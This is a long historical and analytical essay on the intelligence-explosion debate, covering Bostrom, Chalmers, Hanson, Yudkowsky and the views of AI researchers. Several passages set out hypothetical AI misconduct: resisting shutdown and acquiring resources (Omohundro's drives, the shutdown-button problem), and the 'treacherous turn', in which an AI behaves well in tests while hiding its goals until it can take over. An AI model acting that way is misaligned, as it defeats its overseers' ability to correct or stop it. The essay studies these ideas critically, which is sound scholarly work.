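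In a December 2020 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, later MIRI's chief executive, wrote that the private research begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. He was not referring to the work on tiling agents. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon put policy and public communication ahead of all research because MIRI thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. Later that year, the team that had continued the work on the theory of agents left MIRI. The institute still thought that the problems were real and that superintelligence was dangerous. It now wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI smarter than people, a version of the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had marked with a minus sign in 2001.

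## Bostrom's view that superintelligence threatens human survival

Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI in Sweden. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, part of the same circle as Yudkowsky, with whom he often corresponded. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and had a postdoctoral post at Oxford by 2003, two years before he started the Future of Humanity Institute there. Yudkowsky, who had left school early to teach himself, published mostly online, while Bostrom put similar ideas into academic papers, with definitions and premises that other scholars could dispute one at a time.

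### The early papers

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) was mainly a forecast about hardware. Bostrom multiplied the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by calculating the computing power needed to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. If computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. An IBM supercomputer had passed the lower figure by 2005.

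He was less accurate about software. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, the method used to train today's large neural networks, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons.

Bostrom spent only a few paragraphs on what would happen after human-level AI. He expected recursive self-improvement, and added that an AI that had mastered a field could pass its skill to others by copying. Even if nobody improved the software, he argued, faster chips would turn a human-level AI into a "weak superintelligence", a mind with human abilities that runs much faster. These are good reasons to expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but faster chips alone wouldn't make it follow quickly. If chip speed doubled every 18 months, an AI would take 15 years to become a thousand times faster.

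Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term "existential risk" for a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On this definition, a catastrophe with survivors can count if humanity never recovers from it, but a worldwide dictatorship that lasted ten years wouldn't count, though it would be horrible. Bostrom thought that people were badly prepared for such risks because they had learned to handle epidemics and accidents by trial and error, which doesn't work for an event that can happen only once.

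The paper listed possible causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability, a ranking Bostrom offered as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

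A year later, Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years", because it looked much easier than the step from existing technology to human-level AI. The paper also contains his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

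Bostrom still concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because he worried, as Yudkowsky had earlier, that nanotechnology weapons might arrive before a superintelligence that could protect people from them. Whether this conclusion is right depends on how large the risks are and how much safety research can reduce them. For example, if superintelligence carried a 50 per cent risk of extinction now but 20 per cent after some years of research, and waiting exposed people to a 10 per cent risk from nanotechnology, waiting would cut the total risk from 50 to 28 per cent.

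### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom later began a book on catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on AI took it over. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses, and kept Good's narrower idea of an intelligence explosion. To ask how fast one would go, he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

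Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If two equally good teams work equally hard and one makes half as much progress, that team's system is twice as recalcitrant. Bostrom called the formula merely qualitative, since nobody had units for any of its three quantities.

A simplified case illustrates why recalcitrance matters so much. In it, the system's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1, and the system does all the work of improving itself, so effort also equals *I*. Time, *t*, is in arbitrary units.

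| Recalcitrance | Growth | Solution | *I* at t = 0.5 | *I* at t = 0.9 | *I* at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | dI/dt = I | I = eᵗ | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | I = 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | I = 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |

With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 units of time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, a smarter system puts in more effort and each gain also takes less effort, so intelligence grows without bound as *t* approaches 1. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and growth is linear. Machines design better machines in all three cases, so we can't tell from Good's argument which one we would get.

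The infinity in the second case depends on treating improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, showed that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time and adds *I*², intelligence goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, growing extremely fast but never becoming infinite. Intelligence could reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds shrank towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited period. Ord thought it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten them that far.

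Ord also pointed out that the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. So a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially means little without a specified scale.

Bostrom conceded that nothing as fast and as large as a fast takeoff had ever happened "outside myth and religion". He still thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. The effort going into AI would rise, at first because a promising project attracts money and people, and later because the system would do more of the work itself. He also saw several ways in which recalcitrance might be low around the human level:

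- Researchers might lack one key insight for decades. When they found it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it.
- An AI might have specialised skills and a weaker general reasoning ability. Improvements in the general part would make no visible difference until it overtook the specialised part, and then the whole system would improve quickly.
- An AI might learn to read as well as a ten-year-old child, but much faster. Within weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress.
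- People might be able to run the AI on far more hardware than its developers had used.

Bostrom rightly presented these as possibilities, but they give little support for the word "probably". In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, part of a guide to the book, one reader found the case for a fast takeoff weak, objecting that spare hardware and unread text could each give only a one-off boost and that both had probably been used up already. The objection about text has held up well. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of writing long before the models match people at most tasks, so a later model can't get the same boost from reading it all for the first time.

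In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) tried to show that recalcitrance must be high. He argued that becoming more intelligent partly means getting better at prediction, and that a program could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it could get better data, which it has to collect from the outside world.

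This is a good argument against the possibility of a program becoming superintelligent by thinking in isolation. It is much weaker against an AI whose owners buy it new chips and give it new data. A limit could also lie far above human ability. Benthall also wrongly wrote that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance. Bostrom compared research to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the edges are done and easier again when few pieces remain.

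### Chalmers's version for philosophers

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, had already presented the case to his own profession. His paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He used "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than any human and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument was:

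1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step in Chalmers's argument has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, disaster or deliberate decision intervenes. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

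Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that evolution, an unintelligent process, had produced human intelligence, and that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Human reproduction, for example, creates human-level minds, but having more children doesn't produce steadily more intelligent ones. Chalmers thought AI would probably come from an "extendible" method, one that its users can keep improving to get better results.

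The third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more capable than its designers can build one that is 10 per cent more capable again, and so on, the 25th machine will be more than ten times as capable as the original designers.

The main objection, which also applies to Good's paragraph, is that returns may diminish until the gains add up to little. Chalmers had considered this in the paper and replied that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, whose greater ability than an average person's led to the computer.

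The comparison shows that talent matters at a given moment in a field's history, but not that discoveries will come as easily once the easy ones have been made. The philosopher David Thorstad later made this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He divided such a hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. Diminishing returns cast doubt on the claim of accelerating growth, which the claim of a historical break depends on.

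The computer scientist Drew McDermott drew on computational complexity theory in his 2012 reply to Chalmers in the same journal. Most experts believe that for some kinds of problem, the work needed to find an exact solution grows explosively with the problem's size, however good the method. This limits what any intelligence can do, but the limit need not be near human level. An AI, like human engineers, would rarely need exact solutions to the hardest cases.

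Chalmers did not assume that AI++ would be hostile or friendly. He suggested that researchers might first create AI inside a simulated world and watch how it behaved before letting it affect the real one. But he recognized that the simulation would have to let some information out to be useful to its builders, and that this would give the AI a way to influence them.

### From speed to danger

Bostrom had to explain why a superintelligence could take over the world and why it would want to. He answered the first question with an argument about speed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. A six-month takeoff, which many people would call fast, is therefore moderate by his standard.

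A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one project to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom's argument that a project could gain such a lead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If one project is six months ahead of another on the same path and their systems double in ability every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. If the systems double every two years, the leader is only about 19 per cent ahead, and its rival can copy it, spend more or form an alliance. A project could also get a decisive lead through secrecy or size, but Bostrom thought that a slow takeoff would probably leave several projects in competition.

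A project with such an advantage could make itself a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the highest level of world order. He considered why the United States had not tried to do this in the 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and suggested that people dislike risking everything on one war, doubt their own plans and have scruples. An AI might lack these reasons for restraint. A singleton doesn't require a fast takeoff, since countries might agree by treaty to form a world government.

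Dominating the world also requires more than intelligence. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. Human power has grown enormously while human brains have changed little. Bostrom opened his book by comparing us with gorillas, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. But a lone person without tools isn't much of a threat to a gorilla. A superintelligence might need factories, laboratories and cooperative people before it could use its advantage, and acquiring them would take time.

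Bostrom's answer to the second question began with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis does not depend on how quickly machines become superintelligent. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have making paperclips as its final goal. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a superintelligence might be better than humans at moral reasoning, but that its designers would still have to give it the motivation to act on its conclusions.

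Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it. Bostrom replied that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because a machine might be intelligent in his sense without having that kind of understanding. The thesis is plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't show what is likely, so Bostrom also argued that a team of programmers in a hurry might choose a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, because it is much easier to write down than one such as human flourishing. Like Yudkowsky's map of possible minds, this argument is weaker if developers train AI systems on human writing.

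Even a harmless-sounding goal could make an AI dangerous, because of the steps that would help the AI achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), starting with the example of a chess-playing robot. He wrote that the robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because it could not win games while it was off. Omohundro expected AI systems to develop drives to improve themselves, behave rationally, protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources.

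Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some subgoals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Humans could be an obstacle to any of these. A paperclip maximiser could prevent us from switching it off, or use the materials and energy we depend on, without hating us.

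Burden and colleagues describe an attempt by Nate Soares and others to get around this with a shutdown button. The AI will stop people from pressing the button if shutdown is worth less to it than its other options, and will try to get them to press it if shutdown is worth more. If the designers make the AI indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things go badly. Limiting the goal doesn't reliably help either. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain it counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into machinery for counting them again.

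All of these examples assume an AI that will put unlimited effort into maximising something. Burden and colleagues note that people don't obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence doesn't require it. The convergence thesis doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, since a slowly improving AI could seek resources too. But this would be less dangerous if AI systems improved over decades, because people would have many chances to catch a weak one grabbing resources and change the design.

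Bostrom replied that an AI intelligent enough to understand its situation might behave well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to change it or shut it down. It would act on its real goals only when nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". In that case, a long record of good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety. The AI would have to hide its goals consistently from people looking for them, which a fast takeoff would make easier by leaving those people less time to look.

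### How sure Bostrom was

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but he thought the alternative views were worse, especially the usual one that people could safely ignore the subject. He wrote that human-level AI seemed somewhat likely to arrive within the century, but did not claim that a breakthrough was near. In a 2008 postscript to his first paper, he had put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) said that superhuman machine intelligence might never arrive, since some other disaster might destroy us first.

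His conclusion about danger was also conditional. An argument map titled *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* describes existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion, which is itself "a serious possibility". This is much weaker than predicting that everyone will die. But Bostrom used much stronger language elsewhere in the book, writing that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb" in a passage quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. Readers who remember that line but forget the preface will think his argument was more confident than it was.

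Bostrom took many ideas from Yudkowsky, including the idea that the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein is narrow. He was less confident than Yudkowsky and considered a wider range of scenarios. Yudkowsky concentrated on a single AI that rewrites its own code. Bostrom also examined simulated human brains, genetic selection, brain implants and better-organised groups of people, and concluded that the biological routes would probably be too slow for a fast takeoff. He gave a chapter to worlds in which many AI systems compete and none takes control. These worlds worried him too, because cheap digital workers might push human wages below what people need to live.

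Bostrom had less in common with Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines and benefit. Bostrom mentioned historical growth curves like Kurzweil's but put little weight on them, and he gave no date for superintelligence. He thought that brain implants would be very hard to make useful, and that even if they worked, most of the combined system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer. People would still have to make sure that the computer had good goals.

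## Hanson's view that progress will be gradual and widely shared

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most sustained case against a sudden, local explosion. He belonged to the same circle as its proponents, sharing the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Yudkowsky and serving as a research associate at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Another economist, writing for the economics site Econlib, sided with Hanson on how superintelligence would arrive but was surprised that he found it plausible at all.

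Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single hand-coded AI could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. He also guessed that the first machine minds would be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, rather than hand-coded AIs. He expected emulations in about two to six decades.

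### A few changes of pace

Hanson's forecast is gradual only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he expected a break with the past more dramatic than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his own draft, he had written only that such a break might come and might be as dramatic as those revolutions.

Hanson based this view on the very long history of growth, in which total capability rises at a fairly steady rate for a long time and then, with little warning, starts rising much faster. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Within each era, growth slows as people use up the easy ideas, but it also speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas at once.

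Econlib (2008) quoted the resulting forecast that, if the next switch resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster and the world economy would double every week to a month, instead of every 15 years or so. Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months, but either range would mean far faster growth than economists have ever seen.

Hanson recognized that two to four past events are a thin basis for a forecast. He told Yudkowsky there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue as before.

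By "widely shared" Hanson meant that many firms and owners would take part in the growth, which doesn't guarantee that workers would gain from it. In his model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs that suit them best, and human wages rise as computers become more productive. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall.

### Why one project should not run away

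Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. The company sells almost nothing and instead uses each round of tools to make a better one, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without having become unusually productive, even at improving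 its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools got better but the engineers who used them had the same brains as before, whereas an AI could improve the part of itself that does the thinking. This difference is real, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Hanson raised. If building a better mind also takes thousands of small insights, the AI has to find them while competing with everyone else who is looking.

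Hanson then listed conditions that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when rivals can learn from one another, use common standards or buy parts from each other. The first living things seem to have eliminated every trace of any other form of life. The rise of farming and industry was much less one-sided, which Hanson explained mainly by information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other conditions, including how differently the competitors are built. An AI with an unusual design and its rivals might have little use for each other's improvements.

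### The 2008 exchange

Yudkowsky argued from a different history. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which did not change how natural selection works. A few developments, such as sex, did change it and sped up evolution. Humans likewise produced science and technology without redesigning the human brain. In both cases the designer stayed almost fixed while its products improved, but a self-improving AI would have no fixed part.

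He illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant one metre a second, the wheelbarrow moves ten metres in ten seconds. If instead its speed in metres per second always equals its distance in metres from a starting line, and it begins one metre past the line, it is about 22 kilometres from the line after ten seconds. Yudkowsky thought that an AI past the threshold for self-improvement would "foom", the debate's word for a sudden explosive rise.

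Hanson tested this history against the record, reasoning that if changes to the designer matter most, they should line up with the largest jumps in growth. He thought that perhaps two of five major events in the fossil record matched the changes Yudkowsky ranked second and none matched those he ranked first, though he conceded that the record is poor. Yudkowsky had also named writing and science as changes to how people think. Hanson objected that few early farmers could write, and that what people wrote did little for farming. He added that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

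These are good objections to Yudkowsky's account of the past. They count less against his forecast, because in his theory nothing in the past had removed the fixed part. But this also means history could not confirm the forecast.

The two men then argued about what kind of evidence should count. Yudkowsky thought past cases are a good guide when the new case has the same causes, as when estimating the budget of another building project. When the causes change, he preferred to reason about the causes and draw only loose conclusions. For example, human engineers had produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so engineers who thought a million times faster ought to speed it up. He found Hanson's comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He also thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI together nearly assumed the conclusion.

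Hanson replied that everyone has to choose which features of a case to focus on. An engineer who wants to know how hard a hammer hits looks at its length and weight, while a decorator looks at its colour. Economists had tested their ways of describing growth over decades and on many cases, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had used.

Yudkowsky was right that trends can break when their causes change. But his example supports only the conclusion that progress would speed up, and Hanson was already forecasting a hundredfold speedup. They disagreed about who would control the faster growth. Hanson had complained in June 2008, when the exchange began, that Yudkowsky's theory did not yet cover this. In November he was still asking for the best statement of the argument. He finally summarized it himself, and Yudkowsky replied with a few rushed lines about curves.

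### The 2011 debate

In June 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson held a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would. He pointed to human evolution, in which a modest change to the brain of an ape had led to cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees stayed in the forest. Hanson disagreed, citing the history of innovation, in which big gains usually come from adding up many small ones. By Hanson's account, the audience narrowly favoured Yudkowsky before the debate, by 45 votes to 40, and Hanson after it, by 33 to 32.

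In his summary after the event, Hanson said he thought the dispute depended on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If a single insight could make an AI better at finding further insights than the rest of the field put together, its owners might get far ahead of everyone else. He saw no reason to expect insights that large, because most innovations in most fields are small.

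### What thinking earns when it is reinvested

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn his dispute with Hanson into a research problem by asking how much an AI gains each time it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better methods of thinking. He noted that Hanson's equations for an economy of emulations didn't cover minds smarter than any human, or the still smarter minds they might invent.

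He described three possibilities, using the multiplication factor *k* from his earlier comparison with Fermi's reactor:

- *Fizzle* (*k* below 1). Each gain takes exponentially more effort. If an effort of *w* yields log(*w*), and the AI adds that gain to its next effort, the results converge almost at once. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908, and every later one is about 6.915.
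- *Combustion* (*k* slightly above 1). AI does a growing share of the world's work, and economic growth gradually quickens. No single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but added that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
- *Explosion* (*k* well above 1 without any waiting). An AI improves itself by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers.

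The condition about waiting comes from a detail of the reactor. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came out late, and without them *k* was only 0.9946. The reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived, so it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought *k* to 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like the real reactor, while one that can find large improvements in its own code is like the hypothetical one, and its owners' rivals would have little time to catch up.

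Yudkowsky proposed to estimate the returns from several kinds of evidence: the growth of the brain in human ancestors, the effects of faster thinking and larger populations, the improvement of computer chips, and the strength of chess programs as their hardware got faster. Supporters of each view would write down their return curves and say which historical facts would refute them. His own main evidence was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, but thought a longer analysis reached about the same conclusion.

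The human case is more ambiguous than this suggests. Much of the growth in human power came with little change in the brain, as people built on what others had learned. That growth fits Hanson's view at least as well, since the knowledge was spread across millions of people.

Hanson responded by questioning whether intelligence is a single quality that can be used to increase itself. In 2011 he had parodied the idea with a "betterness explosion", in which people who are better become better at becoming better, until the first to start takes over the world. No one fears this, because "better" covers many separate qualities that improve in separate ways. He thought "intelligence" might also be a name for many abilities, most of which depend on specific knowledge. The parody is a weaker argument if some general method improves most of those abilities together.

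### How the two views have fared

AI research since then supports Yudkowsky on that point. In 2008 Hanson had defended Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand as a huge collection of logical statements, because it addressed the need for knowledge. General learning methods have since overtaken hand-built knowledge almost everywhere. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, since a fairly simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that a leap in one narrow task is little evidence of a leap in all tasks at once. Large language models later weakened that reply, because one training method gives them a wide range of skills.

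Competition between developers has looked much more like Hanson's picture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into an index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026, and the typical leader held first place for about seven weeks. This count overstates the turnover among firms, since OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its own o1-mini, and some leads were within the margin of error. But in June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had almost equal scores, 161.3 and 161.0.

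Ideas and methods have also spread to developers who let anyone download their models. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best of these open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones, or six months on a stricter test. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

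Fewer developers are at the frontier than the word "shared" suggests. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Still, a few firms with enormous budgets are very different from what Yudkowsky had in mind, which was something closer to one project in a basement.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's forecast. How much a four-month lead matters depends on how fast the systems are improving, as with the six-month lead in Bostrom's argument. Yudkowsky has since written that his strong prediction applies to an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, and that he is less sure the lower the AI's level. Close competition between weaker systems can't test that prediction, but it is evidence that no single project will have a large lead when AI reaches the threshold. Paul Christiano's later argument for a slow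 takeoff starts from a similar expectation.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each think events have supported his own view. Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning in the 2010s advanced faster and became general earlier than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than he had claimed. But he had also been wrong to expect insight into the design of minds to matter more than large amounts of computing. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one system very unlikely. The system would have to find a way to improve itself far beyond anything its rivals had, and its owners would have to fail to notice or stop it.

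## What AI researchers thought of the idea, 2009 to 2026

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson argued mostly on blogs and in philosophy papers, and few people who built AI systems joined in. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, asked a panel to consider the field's long-term future. The panel's brief named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

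### The 2008–09 panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the 25-member panel. Its members included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team whose driverless car won a desert race in 2005. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of worrying about superintelligence, were also members. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the panel. In February 2009, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

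*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It preferred to draw attention to nearer problems, such as privacy, legal liability for machines' decisions, and malware that could learn about its victims.

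The report does not explain why the scientists felt comfortable. The closest it comes is a remark that progress had been fairly graceful and that AI researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI, but we can't infer from it what would happen once machines could do AI research, which was Good's question.

Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate its different forms, so that technical work could show how likely each one was. The request was sensible, but it fits badly with the advice to reassure the public, because it is hard to know that an intelligence explosion is unlikely before agreeing on what it is.

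Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) came out as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, followed by two comments. The final report had still not appeared. The machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's view reflected the frustration of a field that had waited decades for a breakthrough. He argued that one might come fairly soon, and mentioned deep learning, then a small specialty, as an example of what brain research had inspired. He wrote that simply dismissing the more dramatic scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's comment was much milder. He agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, and thought that nobody needed to struggle alone to draw attention to the singularity, because more and more people would get involved over time, mostly for happy reasons.

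### What had changed by 2015

Selman returned to the subject at a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk on 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the same session, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on its discussion panel, whereas six years earlier AI researchers had discussed such people's ideas without them.

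Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the talk, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that "a good fraction of AI researchers" had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

Selman thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply the perceptual input. He noted that even Stanley had driven around "blind". Now that neural networks could recognise images and speech, those older programs might get the input they needed. The core ideas behind the networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that the field had not predicted this, and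 that many researchers had given up on neural networks. He also pointed to investment by companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu on a scale the field had never seen.

He still saw large gaps, especially in common sense. In an example he borrowed from Etzioni, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a program has to work out that "it" means the table. Language models have since become good at sentences like this.

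These were good reasons to expect human-level AI sooner, but they had almost no bearing on whether it would then improve itself explosively, since people had done all the work that Selman described. The change of mood did not produce a plan either. Selman thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition. He favoured building in safeguards, either as provable limits on what a system could do or as separate AI modules that monitored it.

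The change was also slower among the people responsible for the progress. David Krueger was already worried about human extinction when he went into deep learning, after a neural network's success in image recognition in 2012. He remembers that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with the method, all played down the danger. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, Krueger's colleagues dismissed him as an old-school researcher who had missed the rise of machine learning.

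Krueger recalled that by about 2016, mockery had mostly given way to politeness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had come out, and a leading machine-learning conference had held a workshop on the subject. Bengio had gone from thinking the worry was nonsense to thinking that a few people should probably work on it. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger about his work, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They said that was cool and told him about their own work on computer vision. He felt that they were treating him like a member of a cult and that they wanted to change the subject without causing a scene. Krueger badly wanted his colleagues to agree with him, which may have affected how he remembered these conversations, but the surveys described below found a similar mixture of respect and inaction.

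### Too far away to matter

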